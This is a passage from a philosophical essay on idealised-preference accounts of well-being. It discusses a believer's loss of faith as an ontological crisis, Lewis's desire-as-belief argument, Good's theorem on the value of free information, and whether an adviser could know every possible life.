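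The second rule is to replace the wish with a more general one that doesn't require God to exist. If he wanted to do what is right, he may well go on giving a tenth, or even give more, but he will stay married only if he thinks his vows still bind him. If he wanted to live as his community lives, he will stay married and go to church every week. He might also want to live *as if* he were doing God's will. Deng (2015), in *Religion for naturalists*, asks how far someone who doesn't believe in the supernatural can lead a religious life, and considers *religious fictionalism*, roughly the view that a person can take part in a religion while treating its claims as a kind of fiction. All these wishes generalise the original one, which gives us no basis for choosing between them.

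The third rule is to let him rebuild his aims from scratch. LessWrong's article *Ontological crisis* describes loss of faith in this way. The believer's goals come from a particular view of life and may stop making sense without it, so he has to reconstruct his preferences to suit his new view. He might become a hospice volunteer, or he might resent his years in church and want nothing more to do with charity. This rule gives more weight to the disruption than the other two, but it leaves us least able to say what he would want.

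So under the first rule, the same correction leaves him wanting to end his marriage. Under the second, it leaves him wanting to end it or to stay, depending on the generalisation. Under the third, we can't say what he would want without knowing much more about him.

*Ontological crisis in humans* plays down the difficulty, arguing that a world of gods, oneself, other people and ordinary matter isn't very different from the same world with the number of gods set to zero. This is a fair point about the believer's picture of the world, most of which survives. It is less convincing about his aims, because he based most of his decisions on the gods, the one part he has to remove.

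A wish that rests on a false belief is easier to translate into one that doesn't if its parts can be separated. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who hopes to grow into "a celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. He supposes that this hope would grow stronger over the years even after Fred realised that celestial beings are a myth. This is plausible because Fred can stop hating people without turning into energy. The parts of a wish to please God are harder to separate if the believer cares specifically that *God* is pleased.

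### Translating a goal into a new theory

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, treats the same difficulty mathematically. He uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of the world, including the states the world can be in. If we define the agent's goal in terms of those states and the agent then adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined. For example, a machine might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined, it isn't obvious how it should apply its goal.

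De Blanc's approach is a precise version of the second rule. He maps each state in the new model to one or more states in the old one, with a probability for each. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities. He chooses this map together with a second one in the opposite direction, so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible, both in what the agent will see and in what will happen after each action.

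He tests this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program finds the following map, with locations numbered from the left:

| New location | Old location it maps to |
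|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 1/2 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The old right-hand end had a utility of 1 and everywhere else had 0. On this map, the new right-hand end has a utility of 1 and everywhere else has 0, so the agent walks to the end of the corridor, as we would expect. If its goal had been to stand at old location 3, new location 4 would have a utility of 1 and the middle of the corridor about 0.5. That seems sensible too, since old location 3 and new location 4 are each one step from the right-hand end.

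De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and becomes impractical to compute for large ones. Even in the corridor example, the search settled on different maps from different starting points, and he reports the best of ten runs.

The method faces a further difficulty with the believer. Another commenter on *Ontological crisis in humans* thinks it is much harder to deal with something that turns out not to be real than with something that turns out not to be fundamental. Temperature is real but not fundamental, since a room can still be warm if quantum physics is true. God, on our supposition, is not real. De Blanc's map pairs states that play similar roles in predicting what the agent will experience. Suppose the believer always felt deeply peaceful after praying and took this as a sign that God was pleased. In a world without God, the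 state that best matches "God is pleased with me" might be one in which his own brain produces the feeling. The map would then give him the goal of feeling peaceful, and he would probably object that he never wanted this.

### What is left without beliefs

We could avoid choosing between these rules if people had some basic desires that didn't depend on beliefs, underneath all the wishes that do. We could then correct every belief, keep the basic desires and work out what would satisfy them.

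As Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief*, David Hume held that there are no necessary connections between beliefs and desires. Even in a perfectly rational person, no belief requires a matching desire, or vice versa. One reason to agree is that two people can share a belief and want opposite things. The devil, for example, is supposed to be certain of what God commands but has no wish to obey. Another reason is that beliefs and desires seem to have different roles. If I believe it is sunny when it is raining, I have made a mistake, but I can want it to be sunny without making one.

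In *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Neil Sinhababu (2008) defends a strong form of this view, on which reasoning can change what a person wants only if one of the premises is itself a desire. If Sinhababu is right, the believer can't have reasoned his way to wanting to help the poor just from the belief that God commands it. He must also have wanted something else, such as to obey God. If he reasoned his way to that desire too, perhaps from gratitude or a fear of hell, there was another desire behind it, and so on back to a desire that he didn't get by reasoning.

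A basic desire may still involve beliefs. Someone who grew up in a religious family may want to please God for its own sake. On the Humean view, this desire is distinct from the belief that God exists and might even outlast it. But if God doesn't exist, as we are supposing, neither does the object of the desire. A Humean can therefore identify a desire as basic and still not know which rule to apply to it.

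Hunger, thirst and the wish for warmth are better candidates, since babies seem to have them before they have many beliefs to be wrong about. But these desires give little guidance about how to live. For example, a man who knew only that he wanted food, warmth and company would not know whether to stay with his wife.

T. M. Scanlon doubts that even thirst is as simple as this. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that a thirsty person has an unpleasant dry feeling, believes that drinking would be pleasant, and takes this pleasure to be a reason to drink. In the sense of desire Scanlon thinks most important, a person who desires something finds their attention drawn insistently to considerations that seem to count in favour of it. On this view, desiring largely consists in seeing reasons, so if we take away everything the believer saw as a reason to do God's will, we shouldn't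 expect the desire to remain.

However, a person can see something as a reason without believing that it is one. A man who has lost his faith may still feel on Sunday mornings that he ought to be in church, while being sure that there is no reason to go. Scanlon's view allows for this, because a consideration can still *seem* to count in favour of something after we have rejected it. So correcting a person's beliefs may not be enough to correct his desires, even if desires consist largely of apparent reasons.

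### Lewis's argument

David Lewis tried to refute a simpler rival to Hume's view. According to this rival, a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Lewis's 1988 paper, republished online by Cambridge University Press as *Desire as belief* (2009), begins with a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and easy to get along with. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that it would be good, all things considered, for him to get the job. Lewis's opponent takes this to show that a belief about what is good can move you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm, like wanting a friend as a colleague, and others are cold, and that you acted on a cold desire to hire the best candidate.

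To test the opponent's view, Lewis puts it in terms of credences. Let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job. The *desire-as-belief thesis* is that, for any such proposition:

> Desire for A = credence that A is good

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate Lewis's simpler argument from 1996, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The thesis holds both before and after a person learns something.
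2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how much she desires A. This is the *invariance* assumption.
3. So learning that A is true can't change her credence that A is good.
4. But sometimes it does change that credence.

In the second step, Lewis is using Jeffrey's notion of desirability, which already supposes that A is true, so learning A seems to give us no reason to revise A's desirability. The step may look odd if we think of wanting in the ordinary sense, because people often stop wanting things once they have them.

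An example shows how the fourth step can come about. Suppose you think it equally likely that Meane will or won't get the job, and equally likely that his getting it would or wouldn't be good, and that you consider the two questions unrelated. You then give each of the four possible combinations a credence of 1/4. Your credence that the appointment would be good is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if you learned that he had got the job. Now a reliable colleague rules out the combination in which Meane gets the job and this is good. The other three combinations now have a credence of 1/3 each. The appointment would be good in only one of them, so the thesis gives your desire for it a strength of 1/3. But if you then learn that Meane has got the job, your credence that this is good falls to 0, and so must your desire, which contradicts invariance.

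Hájek and Pettit add that it doesn't help to weaken the thesis so that desire is only close or proportional to the credence, because the gap can be large. But Lewis said that he was defending Hume against only "one sort of opponent", and the argument doesn't count directly against Scanlon, who doesn't equate the strength of a desire with a credence.

### Replies to Lewis

Bradley and List question the second step. They distinguish evaluative propositions, such as "kindness is good", from non-evaluative ones, such as "Meane gets the job". If a person treats the two sorts as independent and learns only non-evaluative facts, then desire-as-belief and invariance are consistent. The colleague's message caused trouble because it mixed a fact with a value. If the two sorts are not independent, Bradley and List see no reason to accept invariance. They imagine a decathlete who is bad at sprinting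 and good at the high jump, and so hopes the high jump counts for more in judging how good an athlete is. If she learned that she would sprint well after all, she might hope the opposite. Unsurprisingly, her evaluations change with what she learns about her performance.

Campbell (2017) goes further in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, arguing from principles Lewis accepted that one of his essential assumptions is false. *Desire, expectation, and invariance* also identifies a conflict between invariance and the standard formulation of the decision theory Lewis used. That conflict doesn't rescue the original thesis, though, because the same paper, without assuming invariance, refutes every version with only two levels of goodness.

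In *Desire, belief and expectation*, John Broome (1991) had already proposed an alternative that allows for more than two levels. He holds that a rational person desires something to the extent of its *expected* goodness. If you have a credence of 1/2 that Meane's appointment would have a goodness of 10, and 1/2 that it would have a goodness of 2, you should desire it to degree 6. Broome thinks that both Humeans and their opponents should accept this, so it doesn't decide between them. There is also some reason to doubt it, since Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that it can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

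Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek prove a stronger version of Lewis's result in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), but they also suggest three replies for an opponent of Hume. She could adopt a form of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about rather than by what they are evidence for. She could deny that decision theory can express her view at all. Or she could say that the refutation applies only to extremely idealised agents and not to people like us. The last reply is not much use to someone who wants to combine desire-as-belief with a full-information account, because such accounts are about extremely idealised agents.

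Hájek and Pettit find another gap in Lewis's argument, which assumes that "A is good" picks out the same proposition whatever a person believes and wants. If what counts as good depends partly on her own state of mind, the proposition can change as she learns, and the contradiction no longer follows. Lewis thought this too easy a victory for an anti-Humean to celebrate, but Hájek and Pettit answer that it is a victory nonetheless. Subjectivists about well-being have some reason to accept this reply, since they already think that what is good for a person depends on her attitudes.

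Lewis's argument therefore seems to defeat the strict two-level thesis but not the broader idea that what we want depends on what we think good. This distinction matters less for the believer than we might expect. Suppose his credence in God is 0.9, and he thinks that staying in his marriage has a goodness of 7 if God exists and −5 if not. On Broome's view, he desires to stay to degree (0.9 × 7) + (0.1 × −5) = 5.8. If we correct his credence to 0, the degree falls to −5, and he wants to leave. A Humean can do the same sum by treating 7 and −5 as utilities instead of opinions about goodness. On either view, we could correct his wish without choosing a rule for him, because he already has an attitude to a life without God.

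Many believers have had doubts and thought about what they would do if they were wrong, so they may already have attitudes about that case. Someone who has never taken the possibility seriously may have no such attitude for us to use. He would have to think it through first, and his answer may depend on how well he thinks as well as on what we tell him.

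## Can knowledge be increased without changing intelligence?

Most full-information accounts would improve the believer's thinking as well as his knowledge, and Yudkowsky lists knowing more and thinking faster as separate changes. We can write what a person would want, having considered the matter, as

> W(K, C)

W(K, C) is her considered wish given knowledge K and cognitive capacity C. Her present considered wish is W(K₀, C₀). With more knowledge it would be W(K₁, C₀), with greater cognitive capacity it would be W(K₀, C₁), and with both it would be W(K₁, C₁).

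This notation assumes that we can change either K or C without changing the other. It also assumes that K and C together determine what she wants, however she came to have them.

The first assumption matters because Sobel's reason for idealising supports giving a person facts, but not obviously making her cleverer in every way. If she can't be given the facts without becoming cleverer, idealising her will include a change that this reason may not support.

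### The rules of chess

The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and they determine whether White can force a win. With unlimited time, someone could find out by working backwards from every possible final position. Nobody has, because there are far too many positions. So a person can know the rules perfectly without knowing whether White can force a win.

Suppose a man wants to buy a house. He has £60,000 in savings and £9,000 a year left after his other expenses, and the mortgage would cost him £15,000 a year for 25 years. He knows all these figures but has never put them together. If he did, he would see that he would be £6,000 short every year and that his savings would last only ten years. He would probably stop wanting the house, without having learned anything new about the house, the bank or his salary.

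Someone is *logically omniscient* if she knows everything that follows from what she knows. Standard probability theory requires this of everyone. If one claim follows from another, a person's credence in the first can't be lower than her credence in the second, so anyone who is certain of the rules of chess must already be certain whether White can force a win.

If a fully informed person knows everything that follows from her information, she already has the results of unlimited reasoning, and making her better at deduction would change nothing. Raising K alone has then raised C as far as it will go, at least for deduction. If she doesn't know everything that follows, better reasoning can change her wishes without any new facts, as it did for the house buyer. But the house buyer learns that his money will run out, so it is hard to say that we raised C and left K alone.

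We could count as knowledge only what reaches a person from outside, and treat whatever she works out from it as a product of her capacity. The house buyer's K would then stay the same while he does the sum. However, a friend could tell him that his savings will last ten years, and this would have the same effect on his wish as better arithmetic. If we tell a person every truth that bears on her choice, we also give her the results of much reasoning that she couldn't have done herself. She will have to take many of these results on trust, like someone who is told that White can force a win but can't see how.

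The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that we should treat reasoning as a kind of learning. Suppose a boy wonders whether 221 is a prime number. He knows that if it isn't, its smallest prime factor must be 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 or 13. He thinks these six possibilities and the possibility that it is prime are equally likely, so his credence that it is prime is 1/7. When he finds that 2 doesn't divide it, this rises to 1/6. Once he has also ruled out 3, 5, 7 and 11, it is 1/2. Then he tries 13, which goes into 221 exactly 17 times, and his credence falls to 0.

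On this approach, a person can be uncertain about logic and arithmetic just as she can be about the weather, and she reduces both kinds of uncertainty by ruling out possibilities. This describes limited reasoners much better than the standard theory does. But it makes better thinking look like a way of knowing more, so it doesn't help us change knowledge and intelligence independently.

### Making room for the facts

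Deduction is only part of cognitive capacity. The young monk who is deciding whether to become a gardener would need thousands of facts about soil, wages, winters and the people he would work with. Nobody can keep so many facts in mind at once, so we would have to improve his memory. But a better memory would also hold facts that have nothing to do with gardening. If he could remember every past conversation, he would remember every insult too, which might change how he feels about the other monks.

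Imagination raises the same difficulty. To compare two lives fairly, he must picture both vividly. Someone who can vividly picture his own old age can probably picture other people's too, and may start to care about things unrelated to gardening.

Understanding some facts also requires new concepts. Suppose a woman has never learned to listen to a fugue, a piece of music in which several melodies overlap. We can tell her that there are four melodies, but she won't know what the piece is like until she can follow them, which takes practice. Once she can, she may find her old favourites dull and want different music, whether we say she has learned a fact about fugues or gained an ability. It would be arbitrary to insist on either description.

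New concepts needn't change what a person cares about. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. At first they think only of dividing it or fighting over it. Then they talk, and realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind. Each can have what they want once they distinguish between different ways of dividing the orange.

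London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, a person can expect to do better if she draws such distinctions before she acts. One condition is that the value she now gives an option equals the average value she expects it to have after more careful thought. Suppose dividing the orange is worth 5 to the arborist, and she expects to discover two equally likely ways of dividing it, one worth 8 and the other worth 2. The average is still 5, but she can then choose the one worth 8.

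This result covers cases in which someone spells out more precisely what she already cares about. London and Mohseni distinguish these from experiences that transform a person's preferences. The arborist wanted to grow new trees all along, so thinking about seeds only showed her how. The woman who learns to follow a fugue may have had no earlier wish that it satisfies. We can't be sure, before we inform the monk, which of them he will resemble.

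### The same argument, earlier or later

Even if we could raise K and C separately, the result might depend on which we raised first. Suppose a woman spends her evenings visiting hospice patients. Visiting them has a utility of 6 for her, and staying at home has a utility of 4. She then hears an argument that everyone she visits will be dead in a hundred years, so nothing she does for them matters and she may as well please herself. The argument is flawed because she will be dead in a hundred years too, so it applies equally to pleasing herself.

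If she hears the argument before her reasoning has improved, she accepts it, and it takes 3 off the utility of visiting. She also stops thinking about the patients, and her concern for them fades, which takes off another 3. Later her reasoning improves and she spots the flaw. This restores the first 3 but not the second, because her concern faded when she stopped thinking about the patients, and rejecting the argument doesn't bring it back. If her reasoning improves before she hears the argument, she spots the flaw at once and goes on visiting.

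| Utility of visiting, where staying at home is worth 4 | Hears the argument first | Reasoning improves first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 6 |
| After the first change | 0 | 6 |
| After both changes | 3 | 6 |

In both cases she ends up knowing the argument and its flaw, and reasoning equally well. But she wants to stay at home in one case and visit the hospice in the other, so K and C don't determine her wish.

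A defender of the notation could say that her knowledge differs slightly between the two cases, since in one she remembers having been convinced. But if we count such memories as part of K, we can't say what she knows without also saying how she came to know it. Brandt would have a better reply, which is to have her picture the patients vividly and often. Her concern might then come back, in which case the order would make no difference. Whether it would is a psychological question, and I don't see why the answer should be the same for everyone.

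An ideal reasoner would avoid at least the part of the problem that concerns her beliefs. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example in which an event has a probability of 0.1. A persuasive claim raises this to 0.4, and further context that weakens the claim lowers it to 0.2. With their probabilities, an ideal reasoner who learned the context first would go from 0.1 to about 0.085, then to 0.2 on hearing the claim. She would reach 0.2 in either order because she gives each piece of information exactly the weight it should have.

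People learn to reason partly by encountering arguments, including bad ones, so we can't avoid the problem by always improving a person's reasoning before giving her any facts or arguments. Reasoning also consists of several abilities. If the woman in the hospice had become better at constructing arguments before she became better at criticising them, she might have found new ways to defend the conclusion that she should stay at home.

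### When free information helps

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that, if information takes no money, time or effort to get, the expected utility of learning it and then choosing is never lower than that of choosing straight away. This theorem in decision theory seems to show that giving a person more facts is safe, however those facts change the person's wishes.

The woman with the glass, whose credence in gin was 0.999 at first, had an expected utility of 8.99 for drinking straight away (with gin worth 10 to her, petrol −1,000 and leaving the glass 0). If she can first read an accurate label, she will drink if it says gin and leave the glass if it says petrol, which has an expected utility of

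> (0.999 × 10) + (0.001 × 0) = 9.99

The proof generalises this calculation. Let Cr(k) be her credence that she will learn k, and let EU(A given k) be the expected utility of act A once she has learned k.

> Choosing now: the highest value, for any one act A, of the sum over all k of Cr(k) × EU(A given k)
>
> Learning first: the sum over all k of Cr(k) × the highest EU(A given k) for any act

Someone who learns the answer to a question before choosing can pick the best act given that answer, instead of having to pick one act to cover every possible answer. She therefore can't expect to do worse by learning first, and she expects to do strictly better if there is some chance that the information will change her choice for the better.

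Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in two unpublished pages in the 1920s. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proves that the result also holds for evidence that only makes something more or less probable rather than certain, such as a faint smell of petrol.

Skyrms also points out that the proof assumes that getting the information will not change the facts the agent is asking about. As an example of information-gathering that does change them, he cites an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that she will update her credences correctly and then choose the best act on that basis. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who would be better off without an experiment, because he expects a parasite in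 his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows.

People without parasites in their brains also misinterpret evidence. Suppose the label is in a language that the woman reads badly. She misreads it one time in five, taking "gin" for "petrol" or the reverse, but she trusts her reading completely. If the glass holds gin, she now drinks it only 80% of the time, and if it holds petrol, she drinks it 20% of the time. The expected utility is

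> (0.999 × 0.8 × 10) + (0.001 × 0.2 × −1,000) = 7.992 − 0.2 = 7.792

This is less than 8.99, so the free information has made her worse off on average. Suppose instead that she knows how often she misreads labels and allows for it. If the label seems to say "petrol", her credence in petrol rises only to about 0.004, because she is much more likely to have misread the label than to have been handed petrol. Drinking still has an expected utility of about 6, so she drinks regardless of what the label seems to say, and she loses nothing by looking. A poor reader can therefore satisfy the theorem's assumptions if she knows she reads poorly, but not if she trusts herself too much.

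Skyrms extends the theorem to someone who is "just going to think" and expects no evidence from outside. The theorem applies only if she regards the coming change in her credences as learning. Roughly, if she supposes that she will end up with a credence of 0.7 in a claim, her credence in it on that supposition should be 0.7 now. If the woman in the hospice knew that she was easily taken in by clever arguments about death, she wouldn't meet this condition, and by her present standards she would have good reason not to listen to them.

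The theorem's most important assumption for idealised preferences is that learning something doesn't change how much an act is worth to a person in a given state of the world. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel, but if she first reads a summary that names the villain, she will prefer the biography and enjoy it less than she would have enjoyed the novel without the summary. Learning can also change a person's deeper wishes, as it might for the monk. The theorem then doesn't imply that the new wishes are better, because it measures the benefit of information by utilities that stay the same.

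Some exceptions involve neither poor reasoning nor changed wishes. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would pick if you had no evidence about either, and has put a dollar in it. A friend offers you a note that names the box with the dollar, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. If you don't read it, you will get the dollar. If you do, you will pick the box it names, and can expect only 90 cents. Such cases are rare, and I wouldn't refuse to inform the monk because of them, though I would worry more about whether he can read the label.

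### Skill with numbers

An experiment on how people interpret statistics gives some evidence about whether the effect of information depends on ability. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave people a difficult problem in which they had to infer cause and effect from data. Suppose, for example, that 300 people use a new cream for a skin rash and 225 of them get better, while 100 people don't use it and 85 of them get better. The recovery rate is lower among people who used the cream, at 75% compared with 85%, but it's easy to conclude that the cream works because 225 is much more than 85.

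Kahan and colleagues also measured *numeracy*, a person's ability and disposition to use quantitative information. When they presented the data as the results of a study of a skin-rash treatment, the most numerate people did substantially better than the others. When they presented the same data as the results of a study of a gun ban, people's answers became politically divided and less accurate. The division was greater among the most numerate people. Kahan and colleagues conclude that numerate people use their skill selectively, to reach answers that suit their politics. For instance, someone might accept her first impression of the data if she likes it and check the percentages only if she doesn't.

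Researchers have had mixed results when they tried to reproduce this. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, asked 746 people in Western Europe about immigration policy instead of guns. They found that people's political views affected how they read the data, but they found no evidence that the division was greater among the highly numerate. Two other researchers, Ballarini and Sloman, reported that they had failed to replicate the effect while testing a way of reducing bias. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's own site, published a guest post questioning whether theirs was a convincing replication. There is also some dispute about how the effect is supposed to come about, which is the subject of *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*

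I would therefore put little weight on the claim that cleverer people are more biased. The result for the skin-rash data is less surprising and more useful here, since it suggests that people with different abilities draw different conclusions from the same table of numbers. Even this is only indirect evidence about idealised preferences, because the experiment compared different people instead of improving anyone's numeracy, and it measured their conclusions from the data rather than their preferences.

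If the effect of information does depend on ability, W(K, C) could still be a well-defined function. The area of a rectangle depends on its length and width, and we can change either one alone, although an extra centimetre of length adds more area to a wide rectangle than to a narrow one. But we can't work out the effects separately and add them together. If we know what a woman would want with more facts, and what she would want with better reasoning, we still don't know what she would want with both. She would leave the cream on the shelf only if she had both, because with the facts alone she might misread the data about the cream and want to buy it, and with better reasoning alone she would have no data to reason about.

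### A smarter adviser as a better-informed one

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh avoid the difficulty by leaving C out. Their paper is about how to pay for information when the seller knows more than the buyer. A seller whose pay depends on how useful the information seems to the buyer will want to give her the persuasive claim and leave out the context that weakens it. The same problem arises when people train an AI system by rating its answers, since the system may have information that the raters lack. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would like to reward the seller according to what the buyer would think if she were fully informed.

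They describe this as a framework for "extrapolated volition", and they take it to capture what the buyer would do if she were as smart as the AI. The buyer has a utility function U, which gives a number to each available act x in each possible state of the world. If K is everything the AI knows, her extrapolated choice is the act that maximises

> E[U(x) | K]

which is her expected utility for x, given K. Her utilities stay the same, and only her information changes. Everyone in the model has the same credences before they receive any information, and everyone updates correctly.

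In the market Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose, the buyer has a language model decide what to buy, and the model can buy information to help it decide. Suppose the buyer is choosing between rice, raw beans and boiled beans. One seller offers the fact that beans are toxic, and another offers the fact that rice is unhealthy. A third offers the fact that boiling beans removes the toxins, to help her decide which of the other facts to buy. If she could use this third fact only to decide what to buy, and had forgotten it by dinner, she would do best to eat the rice. The proposed market therefore lets her keep everything she has bought, and she eats the boiled beans.

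The model works well for beans, because the buyer wants to be healthy throughout and is missing only a few facts. But it leaves out much of what we ordinarily mean by being smarter. A perfect Bayesian has already drawn every conclusion from what she knows, so better reasoning could not help her. If she knew the rules of chess, she would know whether White could force a win, and an AI that had solved the game could tell her nothing new about it. The common starting credences also rule out a smarter adviser who would interpret the same evidence differently. And because U is fixed, nothing the AI tells her can change what she wants for its own sake.

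Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh are aware of some of this. They say K would be very large in practice because it would reflect the AI's "entire knowledge and capabilities", which suggests that they mean K to include abilities. They also prove that a Bayesian expects to gain from information, and compare this to the hope that agents who are not logically omniscient could trust smarter versions of themselves. Their proof is about a better-informed version, so trusting a better reasoner requires a further argument. Hacking's approach might provide one, if it treats the solution to chess as information that the AI has and the buyer lacks.

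The model may reintroduce limited capacity as a cost. In one example, the buyer starts out preferring option 0. A cheap piece of information shows that option 1 is better, and another cheap piece seems to refute the first. A third piece refutes the second, but costs 100. With full information, she would prefer option 1. Yet nobody tells her the first fact, because somebody else could cheaply refute it and defending it would cost too much. If the cost represents the effort of following a long argument, a more capable buyer could follow the defence and would reach a different answer. The cost would then partly stand in for C.

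### Small improvements

The best defence of separating knowledge from intelligence is that we rarely need to change either very much. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of a friend who asks you to bring her orange juice from the fridge. There isn't any, but there is lemonade, so you bring her that, because you think she would want it if she knew what was in the fridge. You have imagined her with one more fact and the same mind. She doesn't need new concepts or a better memory to understand that there is no orange juice and see at once what follows from it.

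We can also sometimes improve a person's thinking while leaving their information almost unchanged. The house buyer needs only ten minutes with a pencil to work out how long his savings will last. Strictly speaking, the answer adds to his knowledge, but that wouldn't trouble anyone deciding whether to let him do the sum first. Arbital lists greater knowledge, fuller consideration of arguments and better self-knowledge as separate directions in which we can extrapolate what someone wants, and separating them seems reasonable for changes this small.

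Order also usually stops mattering when the steps are small. If you walk a hundred metres north and then a hundred metres east, you end up in practically the same place as if you had gone east first. But if you start from the equator and travel a thousand miles north and a thousand miles east, the order makes a difference of tens of miles, because the earth is round. Similarly, it doesn't matter whether your friend hears about the lemonade before or after a good night's sleep, but it might matter a great deal whether the monk becomes far more imaginative before or after he hears every argument against the religious life.

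Many small steps can add up to a large change, so making the change gradually doesn't by itself make it safe. We also can't judge the size of a step by how much it changes what the person wants. A woman who discovers that her husband has a second family learns one fact, and needs no new abilities to understand it, but by the evening she may want a completely different life. The step is small in the relevant sense if she can take in the new fact with the mind she has, and would want the same thing whether she learned it before or after she had rested and thought. By this test, we can be more confident about what she would want if she knew about the second family than about what the monk would want if he knew what it was like to be a gardener.

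## Could a fully informed version of me exist, and would it speak for me?

The woman who learns about her husband's second family can take in that fact with the mind she has. But full-information accounts require her ideal adviser to know what every life open to her would be like, including lives in which she becomes a very different person. Several philosophers doubt that anyone could know this. Even if someone could, the woman might wonder why that person's wishes should decide what is good for her.

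### Learning what a life is like

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argues that the whole approach is unworkable. He later defended idealising against Enoch. The two positions are compatible, because someone can think that better-informed wishes deserve more weight and still deny that anyone could be fully informed.

His argument depends on how the adviser finds out what the lives are like. Suppose the young monk's adviser reads an accurate report of every life the monk could lead. Sobel objects that some experiences contain information that nobody can get any other way. A report could tell the adviser how many gardeners fall in love and how long it lasts, but if he has never been in love, he won't know what it is like. Philosophers often illustrate the point with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent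 her life in a black-and-white room. She seems to learn something new when she first sees a tomato.

If the adviser learned about the possible lives by living them one after another, his memories of the earlier lives could change what the later ones were like. He might spend forty years as a gardener, become young again, spend forty years as a cook, and later enter a monastery. The actual monk prays without knowing what he is missing, but the adviser prays with memories of his other lives, so he is not living the life he needs to judge.

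The adviser could avoid this problem by living each life with no memory of the others and getting all his memories back at the end. He would then have found out what the monastery is like for someone who has known nothing else, but he would still have to rank the lives. He may have thought the monastery best at the end of his life as a monk and the garden best at the end of his life as a gardener, and Sobel sees no good reason to privilege either verdict. The verdict he gives once his memories return is just one more, from someone who remembers being content in the monastery but might not be content there now. He may also be unfit to give one, since Sobel suggests that remembering so many lives could drive him mad.

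A person's judgement of a life can change with her point of view, even when the facts are much the same. Stephen Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, imagines Jackie, a happily married woman who doesn't know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. Jackie sees a film about a woman in the same situation and judges that the woman's life is pitiable. When she goes home and discovers the truth, she may think that her own life is worse than she believed but not pitiable, because it also contains friendships and projects that she had undervalued. Campbell asks whether her judgement in the cinema was impartial or merely cold, and whether her later one is more sensitive or just a way of protecting herself. He thinks these questions are difficult, and the monk's adviser would face them for every life he remembers.

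### Lives that need different people

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that some lives can be fully appreciated only by people of a certain kind. She concludes that the idea of an adviser who can survey all of a person's options is incoherent, though people often think they could choose well if they could do this themselves.

Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains this by comparing the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream instead of peach doesn't change your tastes. But choosing between a sympathetic life, spent attending to other people, and an obtuse one, spent ignoring their feelings, also determines whether you develop certain sensibilities or suppress them. You must be sensitive to other people to appreciate the sympathetic life fully, and insensitive to them to appreciate the obtuse one fully. An adviser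 who could do both would have to change so completely between them that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer either.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. A good novelist, for example, can make us understand both a saint and a boor without being either. But the novelist has a character of her own. If she is kind, she will probably prefer the saint's life, perhaps more because of her kindness than because of anything she has learned about the two lives. So we might accept that an adviser could understand both lives and still doubt that she could choose between them neutrally. Rosati also cites Allan Gibbard's argument, which he credits to Sidgwick among others, that comparing how well two lives would go for one person is as difficult as comparing how well off two different people are.

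Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, worries about the sheer quantity of information. Suppose a woman faces only ten yes-or-no decisions, which gives her 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lives. If each life lasts eighty years, an adviser would need almost 82,000 years to live them all. The adviser would also never finish because, as Shemmer points out, each further moment of life brings information that nobody could have had before.

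A defender can reply that these are limits on human beings, and that a more powerful mind might learn everything easily. Loeb objects that such an adviser would break the laws of human psychology, which are our main guide to how the woman would react to anything. Physicists can reason about frictionless surfaces, which don't exist, because they know what happens as a surface gets smoother. Nobody knows what happens to a woman's wishes as she approaches her thousandth life. The laws of physics may well permit a mind that could remember all those lives without strain, but the less this mind resembles hers, the harder it is to see why its wishes should count as hers.

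### Having a child

The philosopher L. A. Paul finds a related problem in ordinary people's choices. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned without them and also change what she cares about. Becoming a parent is one of her main examples. Paul accepts that a woman without children can learn something by talking to parents and looking after her nephews, but thinks the woman still won't know what it would be like to have a child of her own.

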